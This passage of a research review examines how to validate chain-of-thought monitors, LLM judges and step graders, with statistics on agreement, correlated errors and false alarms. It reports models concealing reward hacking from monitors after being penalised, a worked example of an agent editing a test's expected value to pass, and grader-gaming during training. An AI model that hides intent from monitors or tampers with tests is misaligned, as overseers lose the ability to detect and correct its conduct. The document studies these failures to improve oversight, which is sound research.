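Young explains most of the disagreement with an example. A model writes that the professor suggested B, and that its own careful analysis of the chemical properties also leads to B. The keyword search matches the mention of the professor and records an acknowledgement. Sonnet records none because it classifies the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as incidental. The keyword search therefore measures whether the trace mentions the suggestion, while Sonnet measures whether the trace presents the answer as depending on it.

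Neither classifier can determine whether the answer depended on the professor. But the model switched to the hinted answer in every run in the set, so a trace's claim of independent analysis is probably misleading. Sonnet's label of "unfaithful" is reasonable for such a trace. A monitor for hint use should still flag it, because the professor probably influenced the answer.

The set contains no traces in which a model mentioned the hint and resisted it, so the comparison says nothing about false alarms.

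### What a kappa of 0.06 means

The table compares the pipeline's verdicts with Sonnet's. The last column gives the highest kappa the two could have reached, given how often each found an acknowledgement.

| Kind of hint | Both found one | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Neither | Kappa | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Model's earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
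| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unauthorised access | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grading code | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

For opinions, the classifiers agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97.2% of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on

$$0.972 \times 0.539 + 0.028 \times 0.461 \approx 0.537$$

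of the traces. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

This agreement is close to the maximum possible, even though it looks like almost none. Only two traces contained an acknowledgement that Sonnet found and the pipeline missed. The verdicts on opinions therefore fit a single scale on which Sonnet's threshold is stricter, since a trace that gives the professor as a reason nearly always mentions the professor.

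That explanation fits the other hints less well. The pipeline found no acknowledgement in nearly a quarter of the traces in which Sonnet saw the model's earlier answer as a reason. In one metadata example, a model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". The keyword search found nothing, but Sonnet took the phrase as an implicit reference to the metadata, which seems a generous reading.

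For grading code, the classifiers' overall rates were only 2.9 points apart, but they disagreed on 543 individual traces, or 19%. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters there is therefore true only of the overall rate. The choice does matter for a monitor that blocks responses, because it has to get individual traces right.

### Two constructs or one poor instrument

Young attributes the gaps to two constructs that share the name "faithfulness". But one of the classifiers may instead measure its own construct badly. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no human labels and its classifiers differ in both the question and the judge. A better design would have each judge answer both questions, and have people do the same for a sample of traces. If Sonnet matched the keyword search when asked only about mention, the question would account for the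 gap.

In another comparison, the classification method was at fault. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a language model as a judge to sort reasoning failures into categories by applying a series of tests in order. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so their labels depended on the order of the tests. Swapping two tests changed the most common category for eleven of twelve models. The judge also assigned one category 1.81 times as often as native speakers of the relevant languages did, although most of that excess came from a round with only two problems.

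Human labels need checking too. FaithCoT-Bench includes 1,304 traces from four models with human judgements of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for traces with right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have mistaken each group for the other.

Language-model judges often differ in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. Changing the model or the instructions rarely affected accuracy, but switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Two monitors with the same accuracy could therefore give a developer very different estimates of how often a model cheats.

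*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared candidate monitors on traces with misleading cues and concluded that GPT-4o-mini flags too much and GPT-5-nano too little. Its formulas, however, cannot show whether a monitor flags the right traces. The paper calculates the miss rate by multiplying the share of traces without a flag by the share of answers that the cue changed, and the false alarm rate by multiplying the share of traces with a flag by the share of answers that stayed the same.

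This assumes that the flags are unrelated to the cue's influence. Suppose the cue changes 20% of answers, the rest stay the same, and a perfect monitor flags exactly the changed ones. The formulas give

$$0.80 \times 0.20 = 16\%\ \text{misses}, \qquad 0.20 \times 0.80 = 16\%\ \text{false alarms}$$

although both true figures are zero. A monitor that flagged 20% of traces at random would get the same result.

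### A matrix for monitors

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix compares measurements of several properties, each made by several methods. It can separate the effect of the question a monitor is asked from the effect of the model that judges the reasoning. Suppose a developer says that a monitor detects use of the professor's hint, and a critic replies that the monitor detects uncertainty, because models defer more when they are unsure.

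The developer could measure both properties, hint use and uncertainty, in two ways on 200 questions. First, the monitor scores the hinted traces for each property, and the developer averages the scores for each question. Second, the developer runs the model repeatedly and measures how far the hint shifts the answers and, in a separate batch of runs without the hint, how widely the answers vary. These results are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

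| | Hint use (monitor) | Uncertainty (monitor) | Hint use (reruns) | Uncertainty (reruns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint use (monitor) | (0.90) | | | |
| Uncertainty (monitor) | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Hint use (reruns) | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Uncertainty (reruns) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

This pattern would support the developer because the monitor's hint-use scores follow the measured effect of the hint (0.65) much more closely than they follow either measure of uncertainty (0.40 and 0.25). Hint use and uncertainty are also related to about the same degree when the monitor measures them (0.40) as when the reruns do (0.35), which suggests that the relation is real.

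If the 0.65 and the 0.25 were swapped, the critic would be right, even if the monitor were just as reliable. Because the scores are averages for each question, even the good pattern would not show that the monitor can pick out the swayed traces within a question.

### What published data can fill in

The legibility and coverage ratings by Emmons and colleagues provide a small real example. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated traces from the same five models on both properties. The correlations between the models' average scores are:

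| | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (Pro) | 0.77 | | |
| Legibility (Flash) | 1.00 | 0.75 | |
| Coverage (Flash) | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The raters agree almost perfectly on each property, with correlations of 1.00 and 0.97, and every correlation between different properties is lower. But the raters are sibling models with the same instructions, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. All the scores are also near the maximum, and one low-scoring model, Qwen3 235B, accounts for much of the pattern. Without it, the correlation between Pro's two ratings falls from 0.77 to 0.04.

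Emmons and colleagues have better evidence that the ratings measure different things, because they also damaged traces on purpose. Removing an important step lowered the coverage score while often leaving legibility high. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered legibility. Most of these changes were severe, and the researchers warn that models may produce unclear traces in ways they have not anticipated. Their instructions also give full coverage to a multiple-choice trace in which the model says it guessed at random, so a model could hide its reasoning by claiming to guess.

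Another possible pair of properties is faithfulness and verbosity, which Meek and colleagues combined in a 2025 measure of monitorability. According to Young's summary of their results, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

Different measures of faithfulness agree poorly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposed a test of whether the features inside a model that match its reasoning trace also drive its answer. The results correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the trace, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the content of a step, and 0.30 with a test that compares the trace with the model's internal circuits. The paper describes these low correlations as expected because the tests probe different dimensions. If so, researchers should not report them all under one name. The comparison covered only one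 small model and one dataset, and noise may have lowered the correlations.

### Control over the trace

Some researchers measure how well a model can control its own reasoning text, on the theory that a model with more control could hide more from a monitor. This predicts a negative correlation between control and monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested that prediction on 12 models. Six of its eight control tasks asked a model to add something to its reasoning or change its style, for example by numbering every sentence or writing in Spanish. The other two asked it to omit a given word or avoid the first person.

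Control behaved like two separate abilities. The six addition and style tasks correlated with one another at 0.61 on average, and the two omission tasks correlated with each other at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a combined score would mix abilities that tend not to go together.

The correlations with monitorability also differed between the groups. One test checked whether a monitor could find the steps needed to solve physics problems. On this test, models that did better on the addition and style tasks were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those that did better at omitting words or avoiding the first person were harder to monitor (−0.55 and −0.37). On a test with moral dilemmas, all eight correlations were positive.

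With 12 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.59 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so even the −0.55 could be due to chance. Scores also clustered near the maximum on the physics test and near the minimum on the moral test. Van Deventer and colleagues call their correlations descriptive and did not test whether any model was trying to evade a monitor. They add that many of the addition and style tasks depend on whether a model can stop using its usual opening words, which has little to do with concealment.

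### What reliability statistics leave out

A developer without labels might use the reliability statistics of classical test theory, several of which need only one round of scoring. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why these statistics can reflect the test set instead of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable verdicts on 180.

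A common statistic called KR-20 measures how consistently yes-or-no items rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A closely related formula explains why the value is so low even without errors. With $K$ checklist points whose average correlation is $r$, it gives

$$\frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r} = \frac{10 \times 0.098}{1 + 9 \times 0.098} \approx 0.52$$

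The checklist points were largely unrelated to one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer could likewise raise a checklist monitor's reliability score by testing it on a mixture of obvious cheating and flawless work.

A scorer that never errs got only 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 on the two other statistics, so neither measures the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision, though both resemble it. One is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. The other treats the ten checklist points as a sample and estimates whether an answer would pass on a wider set.

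Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instruction to learn whether it matters, because repeated runs with one prompt measure only random variation.

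### What item response theory adds

Item response theory, which testers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can separate a judge's leniency from its ability to discriminate. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. They gave each judge an original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. In their model, the chance that text $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

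$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the hidden quality of the text, $\beta_{pk}$ is the threshold for score $k$, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that threshold. For a monitor, $\theta_j$ could be how strongly a trace indicates cheating. If a trace has $\theta = 1.5$ and the monitor has $\alpha = 2$, a threshold of 1 gives a 73% chance of a flag. If rewording the instruction raises the threshold to 2, the chance falls to 27%, although the trace and the monitor's sharpness have not changed.

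The method can also help show whether judges and humans are measuring different constructs or the same construct on different scales. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates of quality rose with human scores, though at different rates. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the same construct on a different scale. In an image-editing task, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, so the judges may have been assessing something else. Across the image tasks, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores for individual images barely correlated with human scores.

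That finding required human scores, because the model infers $\theta$ from the judge's own scores. If a monitor consistently scored traces by length, $\theta$ would represent length. Choi and colleagues also say that a reliability below 0.7 suggests a judge lacks the basic capability for the task. Zhu objects that this reliability measure, like KR-20, depends on how much the scored texts differ. All seven judges had reliabilities below 0.7 when scoring whether dialogue replies were understandable, but this might only mean that most of the replies were understandable.

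### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A developer might try to replace missing labels with the consensus of several monitors. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges correlate at $\bar\rho$ on average, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 judges. Using different developers hardly helped: errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between Gemini models.

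Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made a mistake on 4% of the pairs, their recorded errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so their own errors would have hidden the effect of the added wrong labels.

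Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different providers.

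*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models shared so many errors that the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, their verdict matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

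Selecting a judge for its agreement with other judges can make the problem worse, because it favours a judge that shares their blind spots over one that correctly disagrees. Yang and colleagues, for example, chose their classifier of acknowledgements partly because its rates were close to the average of the other candidates.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took more precautions. No judge rated models from its own provider, and the study used human ratings of 300 samples as its main criterion because language-model judges might share biases. This exclusion guards against favouritism, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest it would leave most shared errors in place. Human ratings can expose those errors if people do not make the same ones.

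## Studies of models that grade each reasoning step

Step graders, or process reward models, should be easier to validate than monitors that judge a whole trace, because people can often agree on whether a line of algebra is right. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

To build a step grader, developers split written solutions into steps, usually at blank lines, and label each step. They then replace the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, and train the model to reproduce the labels. To score a whole solution, they use the lowest step score, the product of all the step scores, or the last step's score. They use this score to choose among several solutions or as a reward in training.

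### Three sources of labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released the first large set of labels, PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human ratings of steps in solutions to competition problems.

Human marks are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced labels automatically. They had a model continue each solution from a given step eight times and checked only whether the final answers were right. With $N$ continuations, of which $c$ reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

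$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

The third source is a stronger language model, which reads the solution and marks each step right or wrong.

### Correct now or successful later

Labels based on continuations measure the chance of later success, which can differ greatly from correctness. Suppose a model continues eight times from each of these two steps:

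| Step | Correct? | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 boxes of 15 pens make 170 pens" | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "So we need the number of ways to cover a 3 × 10 board with dominoes" | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The first step contains a multiplication error, but the model usually rechecks the multiplication as it continues and changes 170 to 180. The second step simplifies its problem correctly, but the model usually goes on to miscount the 571 ways to cover the board. The soft labels therefore rank the wrong step far above the correct one, while the hard labels are the same for both. If a weaker model wrote the eight continuations and all of them failed, both of the correct step's labels would be 0.

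Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so these labels are correct by that definition. The definition also suits one use of their grader, which is choosing among several solutions to a problem. When the grader chose among 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 47.0% of its choices on competition problems were right, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote. The validity problem arises when a developer treats the same scores as measures of whether each step is correct.

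One method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges a step by how much the score changes after it. If all eight continuations had succeeded before the mistake about the pens, the chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.75. If only one in eight had succeeded before the step about dominoes, the chance would stay at one in eight. This method would distinguish the two steps, but it would miss a mistake that the model always corrects later.

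### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step graders directly by having them find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Steps after the first mistake don't count, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct.

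Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions. Three of at most five annotators had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. The test may therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

The score, called F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy on flawed} \times \text{accuracy on correct}}{\text{accuracy on flawed} + \text{accuracy on correct}}$$

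A grader trained on PRM800K recognised 86.1% of correct solutions in the hardest set but found the first error in 29.8% of flawed ones, which gives an F1 of about 44%.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three sources of labels. They also had each grader choose the best of eight solutions, a common test that checks only the final answer.

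| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | F1 for finding the first error | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human marks | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human marks were best for finding errors, although they covered the fewest solutions. The new continuation labels were best for choosing answers, but only slightly, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, did better than all four graders. A developer who validated these graders only by how well they chose answers would have learned almost nothing about how well they find errors.

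### Right answers with wrong steps

The two tests can disagree because models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer, the share with at least one wrong step rose from 3.5% in school arithmetic to 51.8% in the hardest set. The 24 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues singled out also had right answers but faulty reasoning.

Most step graders did poorly on these solutions. In the hardest set, which contains 259 of them, the original Math-Shepherd grader found the first wrong step in 14.7%, and the grader trained on human marks found it in 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues' own grader did best, at 64.5%. They trained it only on solutions where the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was.

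Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the public graders each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Errors in ProcessBench often occur much earlier. The researchers conclude that optimising these graders for choosing answers shifted them from judging the process to judging the outcome.

The labels could produce the same pattern without any such optimisation. A grader that predicts later success should give a wrong final answer its lowest score, because no later step can correct it. The high share of lowest scores on the final step therefore shows that these graders depend heavily on the answer, but it does not show whether the labels or the optimisation caused this.

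### Where error detection stands in 2026

General language models now find errors in mathematics better than the best specialised grader, and their lead is much larger in other subjects. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on ProcessBench and on 3,595 new solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, with extended thinking turned off for the general models.

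| Model | Type | Mathematics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step grader | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | Step grader trained beyond mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General model | 83.4 | 63.8 |

Zhang and colleagues released the best step grader in January 2025, but its score fell by more than half outside mathematics. Some of that fall may come from the solutions it graded there, which averaged 13.7 steps instead of 7.1 and came from a wider range of models. The mathematics solutions, from ProcessBench, were all by Qwen and Llama models, and the grader is a Qwen model. But Gemini's score on the same material fell by only about a quarter, so the grader's narrow training probably contributed too.

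The models also made different kinds of mistakes. In flawed solutions, the Qwen grader missed the first error 56.7% of the time and flagged an earlier, correct step 16.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 missed the first error 18.1% of the time and flagged an earlier, correct step 41.7% of the time. A developer who replaced the Qwen grader with GPT-5.5 would catch more errors but get many more false alarms.

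Attempts to make step labeling less expensive have had mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a grader trained without step labels that beat a language-model judge by 8 to 14 points, depending on the part of ProcessBench. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1, and the grader with additional large-scale step labels did best overall.

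### Changing the style or the logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two 7-billion-parameter graders for invariance to wording and responsiveness to logic, the two properties Chen and colleagues require of judges. GPT-4o edited the solutions, and the researchers confirmed the edits with automated checks and some manual review. The table gives the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

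| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a baseless assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style had almost no effect on either grader's scores. The Qwen grader's scores usually changed sharply when a solution contained changed numbers or baseless assumptions, although some solutions with baseless assumptions kept almost the same score. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their text and table contradict each other on which grader detected the mismatches better.

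The Skywork grader may respond weakly to baseless assumptions because it was trained to estimate the chance of success, and an assumption that the rest of the solution never uses does not reduce that chance. The small effect of removing the question is harder to defend, since nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current graders detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. Their edits alone do not support so broad a claim, at least for the Qwen grader. Their training experiment gives it more support. They trained a small model to maximise the score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader. On new competition problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641, but it fell back to 0.472 when the researchers rephrased the solutions. The share of the gain that depended on style was

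$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 0.43$$

The rest of the gain reflected little improvement in accuracy, which never rose above about 4% on the training problems. Rephrasing had barely changed the larger Skywork grader's scores for ordinary solutions. Testing the effect of style on ordinary text may therefore miss a weakness that training can exploit.

With the Qwen grader as the reward, the model learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and the grader gave this a perfect score. The score is defensible as a measure of correctness because the sentence contains no error, but it is useless as a measure of progress.

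In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 solutions by inserting redundant steps, reordering independent steps, or adding phrases such as "clearly". They measured how much each change weakened the correlation between a grader's score and the correctness of the final answer. Adding whole steps can weaken this correlation more than adding words to existing steps.

| Grader | Original correlation | Drop with redundant steps | Drop with reordering | Drop with confident phrases |
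|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Confident phrases hardly affected scores, although an assertive tone affects the scores that some general-purpose judges give. Redundant steps raised the Qwen grader's score by more than 10% on nearly half of the solutions.

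Averaging makes this kind of inflation possible. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

In the earlier example of a ten-step proof with one bad step, adding ten restatements that each scored 0.95 would raise the average from 0.83 to 0.89, but the lowest score would still be 0.2. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score for the Qwen grader, which may partly explain why extra wording had so little effect in their test.

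The reordering results are less certain. Human reviewers checked only 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions the reviewers found, but others may remain, and a grader should mark those down. They also used the final answer as ground truth, so their test can't distinguish a grader that checks the steps from one that checks only the answer.

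### From sound steps to safe conduct

A high score for mathematical correctness is not evidence of good conduct. Suppose a coding model writes three steps:

1. The last test expects 7, but the function returns 5.
2. Changing the expected value to 5 would make the test pass.
3. I'll change it.

The first two steps are true, and the third follows if the only aim is to pass, so none of them gives a grader of correctness grounds for a low score. A grader trained on later success would do worse. Tampering makes a pass almost certain, so that grader might score these steps above an honest attempt to fix a difficult bug.

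This problem is likely to arise with agents. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a single agent action isn't clearly correct or incorrect, so developers have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes. If the outcome measure rewards a tampered test, the step labels will reward the tampering too.

Mathematics may also make step graders look more generally useful than they are. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) predicted that judging the process and judging the outcome would agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a gap of this kind. On a set of mathematics problems, models very rarely combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. When choosing the better of two responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave a flawed critique in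 26% of cases, and a smaller model did so in 44%. The study identified flawed critiques by comparing them with human ones, so some may have been reasonable alternatives.

The labelling rules do not cover conduct either. Sun and colleagues classify errors as knowledge-based, factual, computational, logical or other. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to the steps before it and a reasonable way to approach the problem. All three steps in the tampering example could meet these criteria if the labeller treated passing the test as the problem. A correct step also counts as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, which could penalise honest but difficult reasoning.

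A step grader might still help a monitor. If the professor's hint leads a model to accept a weak argument for B, a low score on that argument could be a sign that something other than the evidence influenced the answer. But models also accept weak arguments without a hint, and a hint can lead a model to a sound argument. The developer would have to compare the grader's scores on swayed and unswayed traces before using them this way.

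A developer may need new labels to train a grader for a new property. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a grader for systems that look up documents. Steps in these systems can be logical but unsupported by the retrieved text, so the grader assesses both logic and support. A developer could similarly label steps for whether they plan or carry out misconduct, then test the grader on four kinds of trace: honest and sound, honest but mistaken, dishonest but sound, and dishonest and mistaken. If the scores separate sound traces from mistaken ones but not honest traces from dishonest ones, the grader is still measuring correctness.

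## Monitors observed in training and deployment

Researchers chose or built nearly all the traces in the studies described so far. Developers also run monitors during training and deployment, on traces that nobody designed as a test. These traces better reflect the conditions developers care about, but few are labeled because people rarely check a trace that the monitor has passed.

### Penalties for flagged thoughts

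OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a short summary of research by Baker and colleagues, reports that a language model could detect cheating by reading a model's chain of thought. Penalising models during training for the "bad thoughts" it flagged left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 0.5 points if the monitor flags its reasoning. Cheating openly earns 0.5 points, and an honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average. Cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning earns the full point, so training favours it.

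Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the same effect, which Google found by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the developer did not intend, also reached the model's written thoughts. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common during training, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of cases with no mention of the hack rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

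If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks the trace does not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Hacks the trace mentions | 888 | 801 |

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in a trace, and no others, would have shown hacking falling by about 10%, while a simple count of suspicious words would have shown a much larger fall.

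In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the thoughts, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The count of silent hacks is less certain. If the features used to identify hacks also appear in some honest solutions, those solutions count as silent hacks because their traces have no hack to mention.

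*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy removes the direct pressure on models to hide misbehaviour. Weaker pressure could remain if developers compare several training methods and keep whichever produces the fewest flags, because that also favours models that misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning.

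### Two explanations for fewer alarms

The share of traces that a monitor flags depends on three things: how common misconduct is ($\pi$), the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate.

$$\text{alarm rate} = \pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose 2% of traces contain misconduct, and the monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags about 2.3% of traces. After further training of the model, the monitor flags only 1%. Misconduct may have fallen to about 0.56% of traces, or it may still be at 2% while the monitor's true-positive rate has fallen to about 26%, since both would produce the same alarm rate.

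OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* includes a diagram of the same problem. Training a model not to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals, may eliminate the scheming or teach the model to scheme better. Google could tell that something was wrong in its run because it also had a measure based on the solutions, which didn't depend on what the model wrote about them.

### When misconduct is rare

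In ordinary use, serious misconduct is probably much rarer than in a training run full of chances to cheat. Suppose it occurs in one trace in 10,000, and a monitor detects 95% of it with a false-positive rate of 1%. A million traces would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 95 | 5 |
| No misconduct | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is

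$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

At five minutes per flag, people would need about 840 hours to find the 95 real cases. They might also stop paying close attention after the first few hundred false alarms.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is that low, an evaluator would need roughly 31,500 innocent traces without one false alarm, because zero false alarms on $n$ traces shows only that the rate is below about $3/n$. Zero false alarms on the 130 error-free physics solutions in the study by Yeadon and colleagues would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.3%.

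A second reviewer can help. If it confirms 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, people receive about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, a manageable load. But this assumes that the two reviewers' false alarms are independent. If the second reviewer accepts half of the first one's false alarms, people still receive about 5,000 of them and precision is below 2%. Language-model judges share many errors, so a developer should measure the precision of the whole system, not calculate it from the error rates of its parts.

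The second reviewer also discards some real cases, which lowers the true-positive rate in this example from 95% to about 90%. A true-positive rate measured only at the first stage therefore overstates how much misconduct reaches a person.

### What developers have published

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed accounts of monitoring in use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system the company disclosed in March 2026, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the actions and reasoning of internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees had escalated on their own, along with others. Matching employ escalations is a useful minimum standard, but employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misconduct, so the result shows little about how many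 subtle cases the monitor misses.

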